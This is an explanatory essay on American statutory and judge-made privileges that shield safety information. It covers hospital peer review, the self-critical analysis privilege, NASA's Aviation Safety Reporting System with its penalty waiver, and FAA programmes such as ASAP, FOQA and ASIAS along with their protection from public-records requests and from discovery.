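# Statutory privileges for safety information in aviation, medicine and environmental auditing

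## The legal tools that shield safety information

Safety privileges, in the loose sense, are laws that limit how information about a hazard can be used against the person or firm that looked for it or reported it. American legislatures have written them for pilots and airlines, doctors and hospitals, and companies that check their own compliance with environmental law. Some prevent an opponent from obtaining a document, while others only spare the reporter a fine and leave every document open to disclosure.

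All of them address the same problem, which is that a firm that investigates a hazard creates evidence that it knew of the hazard. Suppose a factory manager commissions a study of a leaking valve, reads it and puts off the repair. If the valve then injures someone, the study is strong evidence that the manager knew of the leak. A competitor that never investigated would have no such record. The law professor Tracy Hester, in *Privilege by Design* (2022), describes how companies faced this problem in the 1980s. Environmental rules had become so complex that some part of a plant was likely to be breaking one, yet an audit to find the violation would also document the company's knowledge of it. Peter Knight, in *Encouraging Regulated Entities to Comply with Federal Environmental Mandates* (1999–2000), adds that a firm often cannot tell how serious its violations are, or what they will cost,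 until the audit is over and the record already exists.

### How a safety document reaches an opponent

In an American lawsuit, each side can force the other to hand over documents and answer questions before the trial, in a stage called discovery. A party can generally demand anything relevant that no privilege protects.

At trial, the judge decides separately which documents are admissible, meaning that the jury may see them. A document disclosed in discovery may still be inadmissible. The injured person's lawyer may then read it and use it to find witnesses and other records, but may not show it to the jury. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 sets this kind of limit for repairs made after an accident. A claimant cannot use such a repair to prove negligence, because allowing that would give defendants a reason to leave hazards unfixed.

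The federal Freedom of Information Act and its state counterparts provide a third route, which doesn't require a lawsuit. They let anyone request records that government bodies hold, with exemptions for such things as trade secrets and the identity of informants. A report that a firm files with its regulator can therefore reach a newspaper, a rival or a future plaintiff. Knight gives the example of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group that sued Eastman Kodak under the federal water pollution statute, relying on reports Kodak had filed with the government.

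### Five tools, and whom each one binds

An evidentiary privilege prevents an opponent in a lawsuit from forcing the holder to produce a document or testify about its contents, either in discovery or at trial. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 creates one, as do state peer-review laws for hospital committees. Some privileges are absolute, while a judge can set aside a qualified privilege for a party with a strong enough need.

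An inadmissibility rule keeps a document out of evidence but lets anyone read it. Congress applied this rule to the reports of federal air-accident investigators, which no one may use in a damages suit.

A use restriction lets a government agency receive information and learn from it but bars the agency from certain uses, such as building an enforcement case. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, accepts such a restriction when airlines share data from their flight recorders.

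Penalty immunity also binds an agency, but it limits the sanction without protecting the information. The FAA waives penalties for many pilots who report their own mistakes to a NASA-run system, and the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy reduces fines for firms that disclose violations. Many state environmental audit laws combine immunity with a privilege.

A disclosure exemption allows or requires a government agency to refuse a public request for a record it holds. Congress has exempted safety information that airlines submit voluntarily. The exemption does not stop a litigant from demanding the airline's own copy.

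### One accident and four documents

Imagine a hospital that runs its own air ambulance. One night the helicopter comes down hard on the rooftop pad. The patient on board breaks a hip, and fuel runs into a storm drain. Four documents matter afterwards:

- The *original record* consists of the flight data, the maintenance log and the patient's chart, which the hospital would have kept in any case. The log shows that mechanics twice noted a worn hydraulic line.
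- The *outside report* is the hospital's account of the accident, sent to a body that collects such accounts.
- The *root cause analysis* is the hospital's structured internal inquiry into why the accident happened. It concludes that managers knew about the line and postponed the repair to keep the helicopter in service.
- The *official finding* comes from government investigators, who publish their conclusion that the worn line caused the hard landing.

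The patient sues the hospital, a regulator considers a fine, and a newspaper requests public records. The table shows what a typical version of each tool would do if it were the only protection.

| Tool | Original record | Outside report | Root cause analysis | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidentiary privilege | The patient can get it and use it | The patient cannot get it, if the statute covers reports to that body | The patient cannot get it or use it | Already public, so there is nothing to withhold |
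| Inadmissibility | The jury can see it | The patient can read it; the jury cannot see it if the rule names such reports | The same, if the rule names internal reviews | Anyone can read it; the jury cannot see it |
| Use restriction | The regulator can obtain it by inspection and act on it | The regulator can study it but cannot base a penalty case on it | Covered only if the hospital hands it over under the scheme | Usually outside the rule |
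| Penalty immunity | Open to everyone | Open; sending it in time is what earns relief from the fine | Open to the patient | Open; the relief normally survives it |
| Disclosure exemption | The hospital's own copy is unaffected | The newspaper cannot get the agency's copy; the patient can still get the hospital's | Covered only if an agency holds a copy | Already public |

The patient can use the maintenance log as evidence in every row of the table. Most privileges still allow the underlying facts to be proved by other means, so the patient can show that the line was worn and that mechanics had said so. The patient and the hospital will fight hardest over the root cause analysis, because it alone explains why nobody replaced the line. The outside report is vulnerable because a firm that shows a confidential document to an outsider may lose any privilege the document had. A legislature that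 wants such reports therefore usually has to protect the act of sharing as well.

### The privilege that judges made and then abandoned

Some safety statutes are older than the case law on internal reviews, but the case law shows why firms could not rely on the courts alone to protect those reviews. It begins with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970). Frank Bredice died in a Washington hospital in December 1966, and his estate sued for malpractice and asked for the minutes of the staff meetings at which doctors had discussed his death. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused the request. The hospital had to hold such meetings to keep its accreditation, and the doctors spoke on the understanding that their discussions were confidential. Judge Corcoran wrote that constructive criticism "cannot occur in an atmosphere of apprehension" that a colleague's remark will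 be used in a malpractice suit. He recognised a qualified privilege, which could be overcome only in extraordinary circumstances. The opinion mentions one doctor's testimony and cites no data on what hospitals do when litigants can obtain their minutes.

Lawyers soon claimed the same protection for employment studies, accident reports and internal investigations, calling it the self-critical analysis privilege. A three-part test emerged from a 1983 note in the *Harvard Law Review*. The document must come from a party's critical analysis of itself, the public must have a strong interest in the free flow of such information, and discovery must be likely to curtail that flow. Courts added that the party must have intended the document to be confidential and kept it so.

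Few claimants could count on courts to apply the self-evaluative privilege. *Dispelling Suspicions as to the Existence of the Self-Evaluative Privilege* (Lindsay and Solbakken, 1999) defends the privilege, but its footnotes list 25 rulings by federal trial judges in New York, of which only 12 applied it. Neither of the two rulings on accident reports in injury suits did. Later decisions were also inconsistent. In *Granberry v. Jet Blue Airways* (2005), a federal court refused to protect an airline's incident and equipment-damage reports. In *Block Island Fishing, Inc.* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts protected a review that followed a collision at sea, though it did not regard the privilege as clearly established.

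The fullest judicial answer to *Bredice* is *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Kevin Dowling, first mate on a cruise ship, hurt his back when he slipped on oil that he said had leaked onto the deck from a defective mooring fitting. The company withheld most of its safety committee's minutes, and a jury found in its favour, but the appeals court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that firms have strong motives to review safety even if a court may later read the results, above all the wish to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow them. It observed that car makers had gone on testing even after a cost memorandum exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. The judges were more sympathetic to inquiries held after an accident, when a lawsuit is already likely and candour is riskier. On that reasoning, the hospital's root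 cause analysis would have a stronger claim to protection than the minutes of its routine maintenance meetings.

*Dowling* concerned voluntary reviews, but a different argument led to the same result for compulsory ones. According to Horty Springer's summary of *Tortorici v. Goord* (2003), a New York federal court denied protection to a psychiatric provider's quality reviews because state law required them, so disclosure could not discourage anyone from writing them. Together, the two rulings leave little protection, because a firm would hold voluntary reviews anyway and the law compels the others.

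The U.S. Supreme Court has never ruled on the self-critical analysis privilege, but it has rejected a similar one. In 1985 the University of Pennsylvania denied tenure to Rosalie Tung, who then alleged discrimination by race, sex and national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates such charges, demanded her tenure file and those of five male colleagues. The university asked for a qualified privilege for its confidential peer reviews, which the Court unanimously refused in *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990). Congress had extended the discrimination statute to universities and given the EEOC access to any relevant evidence. To protect confidentiality, it had added only a criminal penalty for EEOC staff who publicise what they obtain before proceedings begin. The Court wrote that balancing such interests "is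 particularly a legislative function". It expected many similar claims from publishers, musicians and law firms if it recognised the privilege. It also doubted that disclosure would make reviewers less candid, since some who expect exposure may simply support their judgments with better examples.

Lindsay and Solbakken think lower courts have read too much into this case and into an earlier one on accountants' papers. The accountants lost because a tax statute gave the government sweeping access, and few internal reviews fall under any such statute. The argument has some force, and the U.S. Supreme Court did create a new privilege, for psychotherapists and their patients, in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). But a hospital deciding what to put in writing needs to know beforehand whether a court will recognize a privilege. In California, only statutes can create privileges, according to Lexplug's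 summary of *Cloud v. Superior Court*, so the courts there could not have created one for the hospital.

### Rule 501 and the limits of state statutes

A state legislature can make a privilege certain in its own courts, but federal courts apply Rule 501 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (United States Code, 2023). The rule's drafters had proposed nine specific privileges, none of them for internal reviews. Congress removed the list and left federal judges to develop privileges case by case, "in the light of reason and experience". The Constitution, a federal statute or a Supreme Court rule can override the judges' decisions. State privilege law governs in federal court only in civil cases, and only for claims or defences decided under state law.

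The hospital's protection therefore depends on who sues and why. If the injured patient lives in another state and brings an ordinary negligence claim in federal court, the state's peer-review privilege applies. If a mechanic claims that the hospital fired him in violation of a federal civil rights statute, federal privilege law applies, and the judge may order the hospital to produce the same root cause analysis. The state privilege also does not bind the court in a federal prosecution.

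Many suits combine state and federal claims. A Senate committee that worked on the rule wrote that if two privilege laws conflict over a piece of evidence, the one that admits the evidence should prevail. In *Smith v. Alice Peck Day Memorial Hospital* (1993), a doctor who had lost her right to practise at the hospital brought seven state claims and three federal ones in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. The judge ordered the hospital to hand over files for which it had claimed a "quality assurance" privilege. When a hospital committee writes its analysis, it cannot know which claims a later suit will include.

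### The case for shields, and what they cost

The argument for a statutory shield has three premises: fear of liability deters firms from investigating, a shield removes that fear, and the resulting investigations reduce harm. If any of these is false for a particular shield, that shield deprives injured people of evidence without improving safety.

*Bredice* and *Dowling* contain opposing guesses about the effects of fear. Knight cites a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey in which companies said they would audit more often if nobody could use the results against them, but companies that want protection have an incentive to say so. Better evidence comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods held more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often tell data breach investigators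 to make no recommendations, and increasingly tell them to write no final report. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), lawyers restricted written reports further partly because a court had made the bank Capital One give its breach report to the customers suing it.

In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (October 2025), the D.C. Superior Court examined messages in which company researchers relayed lawyers' advice to "remove" or "block" research on harm to teenagers because of the lawsuits Meta faced. The judge found probable cause to believe that the advice furthered a crime, fraud or similar misconduct, though she did not find that Meta had committed any. Under the crime-fraud exception, a finding of probable cause lifts the ordinary protection for legal advice. Meta called the exchanges routine and appropriate, according to Engadget's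 *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Courts have since divided. Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, reports that a California federal judge declined to apply the exception to certain Meta research documents, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) reports that the D.C. appeals court left the D.C. order in place in July. In both the breach cases and the Meta case, someone had already investigated. Fear of litigation seems to affect the decision to investigate less than it affects what investigators may write down and whom they may tell.

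The effect of a legal shield depends on its terms. Firms without a safety statute rely on attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and this can distort the inquiry. In *Greer v. County of San Diego* (2025), a Ninth Circuit majority let the sheriff's department keep its reviews of deaths in custody confidential, accepting that their primary purpose was to assess and avoid legal liability. One judge dissented in part, noting that some of the reports had no record of a lawyer being present. California's state auditor had already criticised the department's review board for passing over natural deaths, about half of the total, partly because they carried little legal risk. Of eighteen cases the board did consider, six led to substantive changes in policy, procedure or training. A confidential review can therefore leave a hazard uncorrected.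 Hester, who favours some protection for audits, concedes that nobody knows with certainty how much promises of secrecy change what regulated firms do.

Critics usually object that these privileges hide evidence from people injured by the hazard. Defenders reply that the underlying facts stay open, which is true of a fact such as a worn hydraulic line. But an injured person often has to prove what the firm knew and how it responded. The Ninth Circuit in *Dowling* listed what internal reviews can reveal: whether the company thought the condition dangerous, whether it assigned anyone to fix it, and what that person did. A claim for punitive damages may require proof of malice, which a maintenance log will rarely supply. The Supreme Court similarly observed of tenure files that any "smoking gun" is probably in the confidential papers.

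Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the confidentiality of breach investigations whether or not lawyers are involved. In return, firms would have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. A similar rule for the air ambulance would give the patient the flight data and a technical account of the worn line, but the hospital could keep the managers' reasons for postponing the repair confidential.

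## Aviation's confidential reports and the waiver of penalties

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary, confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else who uses American airspace. NASA runs the system with funding from the FAA, which licenses and disciplines many of these people. Limits on how reports can be used and immunity from penalties protect reporters, but neither creates a privilege in a lawsuit.

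### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, in cloud. Its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe. The aircraft hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. According to *ASRS*, NASA's history of the reporting system, the United pilots reported their escape to the company, which warned all its own pilots but had no means of warning TWA's.

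The FAA first tried to fill this gap itself. Its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) invited reports of any hazard. If anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the agency would waive discipline against everyone involved, except in cases of recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crime or accident. It would also keep names confidential on written request, as far as the law allowed. But the reports went to an office at FAA headquarters.

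Most aviation organisations opposed the programme. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust partly to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose participants believed that the agency had manipulated or left out the data they supplied. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, who directed ASRS, gives the more general reason that people hesitate to describe their own errors to an authority that can discipline or fine them. The FAA had promised not to do so, but pilots had to trust the FAA itself to keep that promise.

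The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA could not fine pilots or suspend their licences, and its researchers in California were already studying human error and wanted the data. The two agencies agreed that NASA would not release anything that might identify a reporter, and that the FAA would not seek it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976.

### From the pilot's form to the public database

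A pilot who wants to report an incident fills in a form, nearly always online. It has a narrative section and an identification strip with the pilot's name and address. NASA stamps the strip with the date and time and returns it to the pilot as a receipt.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They look first for reports that the system does not protect. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). NASA includes the reporter's name in both cases.

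With any other report, an analyst removes everything that could identify the pilot or anyone else mentioned, after telephoning the pilot if a detail needs clearing up. NASA keeps no copy of the strip and eventually destroys the original report. This protects the pilot in practice without relying on a court or a records officer, because NASA cannot hand over a name it no longer has. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular now in force, states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

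Analysts combine reports of the same event into one record and code the more useful ones by characteristics such as the type of problem. The coded records go into a database that anyone can search. Fewer than 20% of reports reach the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, though NASA keeps a broad classification of the rest. NASA warns users in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not check whether the accounts are true.

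When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix the problem, without waiting for the report to enter the database. NASA cannot order a repair, so the recipient decides whether to act. In 2023, after an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, an airport representative promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Eisenbraun describes an older case that more closely resembles the Dulles crash. On a moonless night near Las Vegas, a controller cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot had to ask at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA already had a similar report from another pilot. It told the FAA, which changed its procedures there.

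NASA also publishes a monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*, which reprints excerpts from reports and explains their lessons. Reynard considers this kind of feedback essential, because most people stop reporting if they see nothing come of it.

### What the FAA gives up, and what it keeps

The use restriction is a binding regulation, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (14 CFR 91.25). It bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents or crimes. The quoted words prevent the agency from using a report as a lead to collect fresh evidence. But if the FAA learns of the violation another way, for instance from a controller, it can investigate and bring a case.

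The waiver of penalties applies to those cases. It rests on FAA policy, set out in Advisory Circular 00-46F, which does not have the force of law. The FAA will not impose a fine or suspend a certificate (the pilot's licence) if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or an FAA action that shows the person to be unqualified or incompetent.
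- No FAA enforcement action has found that the person committed another violation in the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known of it.

Even when the FAA waives the penalty, it may formally find that the pilot broke the rules. That finding can disqualify the pilot from another waiver for the next five years.

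The last condition, the ten-day deadline, used to be stricter. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) explains that pilots often learned of a problem only when an FAA inspector called several weeks after the flight, when the deadline had already passed. Many officials granted the waiver anyway, and the FAA made this practice official in the 2011 edition of the circular.

### A pilot strays into controlled airspace

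Suppose a private pilot misreads a chart on a Sunday and flies through the controlled airspace around a large airport without the required clearance. No other aircraft is nearby. The pilot notices the mistake at home that evening and files an ASRS report on Wednesday, explaining that two reservoirs look alike from the air. Meanwhile, a controller who saw the aircraft on radar has told the FAA, and an inspector calls the pilot four weeks later.

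The FAA inspector has the radar record but will never see the pilot's report. As Air Facts Journal points out, the FAA usually has other information that leads it to investigate. If the agency finds a violation that would ordinarily bring, say, a thirty-day suspension, the pilot can produce the stamped strip as proof of filing, and the FAA waives the suspension but keeps the finding. If the same pilot strays again two years later, the waiver will not apply, even if the pilot reports it the next morning.

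If the pilot had instead crossed the airspace on purpose to save fuel, the waiver would not apply. The FAA still could not use the report to prove intent, because the regulation excludes only accidents and crimes from its protection. If the pilot had collided with another aircraft, NASA would have forwarded the report with the name attached, and the pilot would have lost both protections. If no controller had noticed anything, the FAA would have no case and could not use the report to build one, but NASA would still learn about the reservoirs.

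Nobody in the example is hurt, so nobody sues, and Reynard notes that this is true of the vast majority of incidents. This makes ASRS easier to run than a reporting scheme for hospitals, where a report may concern a patient who has already been injured. The regulation restricts only the FAA. It would not stop an injured passenger's lawyer from demanding the pilot's own copy of the report, so the success of ASRS is weak evidence about privileges that keep reports out of damages suits.

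### Did immunity bring in the reports?

The FAA has changed its promises to reporters several times, and each change is a rough test of what makes people report. The agency had asked pilots to report near collisions since 1959 but believed that many kept quiet for fear of punishment. The first change came with the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), which introduced an immunity meant to last one year. The agency would take no action against anyone involved in a near collision that was reported to it, even if its own investigation then uncovered a violation. That December, the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968) called the reporting successful and extended the immunity through 1969, and the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended it again. The agency withdrew the immunity on December 31, 1971, according to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972),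 though it kept asking for reports.

Eisenbraun writes that report volume then "fell dramatically", until there were too few reports to be useful. The theory of safety shields predicts this fall, but the evidence for it is thin. Eisenbraun gives no figures and relies on congressional hearings in 1979, at which aviation groups were defending a later immunity. Eisenbraun also dates the withdrawal to about a year after the programme began, but the FAA's circulars show that the immunity lasted four years. Reporting probably fell, but by an unknown amount.

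The 1976 change is more informative, because NASA took over collecting the reports from the FAA while the FAA's waiver stayed much the same. Eisenbraun, again citing the hearings, reports that volume rose about tenfold. NASA received 1,464 reports in the system's first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, a summary of its early results. If the tenfold figure is even roughly right, the promise of immunity did little to encourage reporting while pilots still had to report to the regulator.

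In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed to keep reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) confidential but abolish the waiver of penalties for pilots who filed them. Bond told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank ASRS forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also argued that the FAA already knew of most of the problems that ASRS identified.

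John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, disputed the count. He attributed about 28% of the blocked cases to the FAA's failure to ask NASA within 45 days whether anyone had filed a report, as the rules then required. In another 40%, he found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. The pilots' and controllers' organisations warned that people would stop filing reports without the waiver.

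The present system dates largely from a compromise between the two sides. Since July 1979 the waiver has covered only the person who files, who must prove they filed and have a clean record. Before then, one report protected everyone involved, and the FAA dropped its investigation as soon as it learned of the report.

Reporting increased under the new rule. In the late 1970s NASA received about 5,500 reports a year. By the mid-1990s it had received more than 297,000 in total, an average of some 15,000 a year. Part of the increase may come from the rule itself, since Eisenbraun foresaw that two pilots who shared a mistake would now each have to file. But the figures don't support the claim that the system needed broad immunity to survive. Reynard concludes that a reporting system could conceivably succeed without a waiver of penalties, but not without a ban on using the reports. The history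 fits that view, although the FAA has never removed the waiver entirely, so nobody knows how many pilots would report without it.

### What the number of reports can show

ASRS received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to the trade publication AIN (2025). NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of over 2.3 million reports since 1976 and more than 8,150 alerts. ASRS received 8,846 reports in February 2026, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots.

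ASRS report counts cannot give an accident rate, because ASRS sends accident reports elsewhere and does not count accidents. They also cannot give a reliable rate for lesser events, because the share of those events that people report is unknown. That share varies with how many people have heard of the system and how worried they are about a penalty. NASA warns that near collisions may seem more common in one area only because pilots there know ASRS better. It treats the number of reports of a given kind of event as a minimum for the true number, though even that assumes that the unverified reports are accurate.

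Estimating a rate requires a different method, such as asking a sample of pilots how often something has happened to them. NASA began such a survey, intending to make it permanent, but curtailed it in January 2007, according to *Aviation Safety*, a review by GAO, the congressional watchdog.

Counts of safety reports can mislead, as the FAA's near-collision figures did in the 1980s. In 1981 the government fired about three-quarters of the country's air traffic controllers for striking. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, recounts that the FAA then cited a falling number of near-collision reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before. A consumer group, the Aviation Consumer Action Project, obtained the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many had never entered the agency's database. The FAA later raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299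 to 589. Near-collision reports had in fact been rising since the strike.

But the corrected figures did not prove that flying had become more dangerous either. Pilots decided for themselves what counted as a near collision, with no minimum distance, and reports tended to rise with air traffic. In 1985, after tightening its procedures for logging reports, the FAA recorded 777 near collisions. There were 24 midair collisions that year, the second-lowest total in twenty years.

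The same caution applies when an agency presents a rising count as good news. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA called the 2023 surge a positive indication of a healthy safety culture. NASA may have been right, but the 106,087 reports ASRS received that year were slightly fewer than the 107,879 it received in 2019. The total had fallen to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and few people would attribute that fall to a decline in safety culture. Airlines can also now send copies of their internal reports to NASA electronically, which adds to the total even if pilots are no more candid than before.

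A decline in reports is just as ambiguous. Reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a separate programme for smaller operators, declined over the first half of 2025. According to AIN, the foundation's possible explanations included seasonal effects, better training and safer flying, but it cautioned that employees might have been reporting less.

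## Airline safety data shared with the regulator

An airline holds far more safety information than its pilots send to NASA, including employees' internal reports, recordings from its aircraft and knowledge of its own rule violations. The FAA runs a separate programme for each of these three, and gives up some of its power to punish in return for the information. A fourth programme pools the data so that one airline can learn from another's near-accident, as TWA could not before the 1974 crash near Dulles.

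### What each programme collects

Suppose an airline crew sets the wrong altitude during an approach and levels off 400 feet too low before correcting the mistake. The flight lands safely.

The first officer can report the error through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which the airline runs for its own employees. A committee drawn from the airline's management, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept the report. NASA's system doesn't involve the FAA in this way, and the union's presence lets it watch how the FAA behaves. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on a January 2025 crash near Reagan National Airport, lists the conditions for acceptance: an employee's report must be timely and detailed, and any violation must be inadvertent and free of gross negligence. The committee rejects reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol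 or deliberate falsification. Once it accepts a report, nobody may use that report as the basis for discipline, and the committee looks for ways to prevent a repeat.

A flight recorder registers when an aircraft flies too low, even if nobody reports it. Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), airlines routinely collect recorder data and analyse the trends, which FAA inspectors may examine. An FAA regulation, 14 CFR 13.401, bars the agency from using data from an approved programme in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

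While looking into the event, the airline may discover that it skipped a required lesson on altitude settings for dozens of pilots. That is the company's own violation, which it can report under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. If the airline reports the violation before the FAA finds out, stops it and corrects its cause, the agency normally closes the case without a fine.

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) combines ASAP and FOQA data from many airlines with controllers' reports, radar tracks and weather records. A contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details and gives participants summaries and dashboards. ASIAS looks for patterns and does not evaluate individual events. According to the NTSB, it had 42 participants in 2012 and more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines, and it held digital data from over 32 million flights.

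| Programme | What goes in | Who sees it | What the FAA gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | Employees' accounts of errors and hazards | The committee of airline, union and FAA; ASIAS | Discipline based on an accepted report |
| FOQA | Flight-recorder data | The airline; FAA inspectors; ASIAS | Enforcement based on the data, except for criminal or deliberate acts |
| Voluntary disclosure | The airline's account of its own violation and how it will fix the cause | FAA inspectors and their supervisors | The fine, if the airline meets the conditions |
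| ASIAS | Pooled data from airlines, controllers and radar | Participants see summaries; the NTSB has limited access | Nothing further |

### Keeping the FAA's copy from the public

These promises limit the FAA's enforcement, but they do not determine what it must release under the Freedom of Information Act. The FAA's *14CFR Part193* (2022) describes reluctance to share data as impeding the growth of such programmes.

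Congress first protected voluntarily submitted safety information in 1996, with section 40123 of the U.S. Code. The section forbids the FAA, and any agency that receives the information from the FAA, to disclose safety or security information that someone provided voluntarily. This protection applies only if the FAA finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing that type of information, that the information helps the FAA do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with the FAA's safety and security duties. Part 193 of the FAA's regulations sets out how the agency designates a programme as protected. It also lets the FAA release protected information for some purposes, such as investigating a crime or correcting a continuing hazard.

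In 2012 Congress added section 44735 to Title 49 of the U.S. Code. The section lists the protected material, so the FAA no longer needs to make findings for each programme. The list covers ASAP and FOQA data, audits of routine flights, and information produced for a safety management system, which is an organisation's standing procedure for finding and controlling hazards. It also covers ASIAS analyses based on any of these. It does not include voluntary disclosure reports, so an airline that wants those kept secret must rely mainly on section 40123.

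Congress was more suspicious of voluntary disclosure in the same 2012 law. An airline that can avoid a fine each time it discloses a violation has little reason to fix the underlying cause. Congress therefore told FAA inspectors to verify that airlines were correcting the causes of the violations they disclosed. Before closing a case, an inspector must also confirm that no violation with the same root causes had already been found by an inspector or disclosed by the airline. A supervisor must then approve the result. Congress also ordered the Transportation Department's inspector general to study whether the FAA was preventing abuse of the programme.

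Section 44735 originally covered only information that no other law required an airline to submit. A 2020 amendment added some submissions under an aircraft certification law, and the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 added anything submitted for the development or operation of a safety management system, "including a system required by regulation". The 2024 act also extended the ban to other federal agencies that receive the information from the FAA, while preserving the NTSB's authority to investigate accidents. A provision reproduced in *49 U.S.C. · Chapter 401* gave the FAA 180 days, until mid-November 2024, to review and update Part 193 so that it protects data from voluntary safety programmes.

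The original argument for secrecy was that people would stop volunteering information without it, and this applies less easily to compulsory systems. Kenneth Quinn, then general counsel of the Flight Safety Foundation, an industry-supported safety group, raised this objection to similar plans in Europe in 2012. He supported strong protection for voluntary reports, but said that disclosure could not discourage reports that people had to file, and that the public should be able to look up failures and defects. The objection is strongest for reports with fixed contents, such as a notice that a part has failed. It is weaker for safety management systems, which also depend on how frankly employees describe hazards, because a company can comply with the regulation while writing down very little.

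### The airline's own copy

Now suppose another of the airline's aircraft descends too low and crashes. A newspaper asks the FAA for any ASAP reports of altitude errors at the airline, and the FAA refuses under section 44735. A passenger's family sues the airline and demands the same reports to show that it knew of the hazard. Sections 40123 and 44735 do not help the airline, because they restrict only what federal agencies may disclose and do not mention an airline's files or what a court may order.

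Quinn gave the industry the same warning after the 2012 law passed, saying that despite the protection from public-records requests, a grand jury or the families of people killed in a crash could still subpoena the information.

An airline facing a demand for its safety data in a lawsuit has to ask the judge to recognise a privilege that Congress did not enact, and judges have disagreed about whether to do so. On December 20, 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 hit a mountain while approaching Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. Victims' families sought the airline's ASAP material, and in 1997 a federal court in Florida recognised a qualified privilege for it because the court was concerned that pilots would otherwise stop reporting.

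On August 27, 2006, a Comair jet crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, after trying to take off from the wrong runway, which was too short. The crash killed 49 of the 50 people on board. Comair claimed a privilege for its Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) reports, but the federal court in Kentucky rejected the claim. Quinn's talk summarised a similar ruling by an American magistrate, who found that the common law contained no such privilege and that no act of Congress kept an airline's ASAP database out of court.

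Neither ruling binds other courts, so an airline cannot predict which view a judge will take. The statutes favour the Lexington result. Congress has legislated on this information at least four times since 1996, and each time it limited disclosure by the government but did not restrict discovery. A judge who follows the Supreme Court's reasoning about university tenure files could conclude that Congress chose not to protect the information from discovery.

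The Flight Safety Foundation has asked Congress for a "qualified exception" from discovery for ASAP, FOQA and ASIAS, modelled on the existing protection for cockpit voice recordings. Under Quinn's version, a court would admit the material only if a party could not get the information elsewhere and needed it for a fair trial. Even then, the judge could remove names or seal the proceedings. The family in the example might still get the earlier altitude reports if nothing else showed what the airline knew.

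### Has the threat of lawsuits stopped the sharing?

In *Safety Chill* (2011), Barry Wiszniowski, who chaired the flight safety division of the Air Canada Pilots Association, predicted serious harm from court-ordered disclosure. The paper describes Canadian rulings that opened cockpit recordings to litigants and gave a pilot's safety report to a workplace health committee. Wiszniowski wrote that the information would "simply disappear" if pilots lost confidence in the protections. But one Canadian judge, in a case that Quinn cited with disapproval, found no evidence that releasing cockpit recordings would make pilots less candid with each other.

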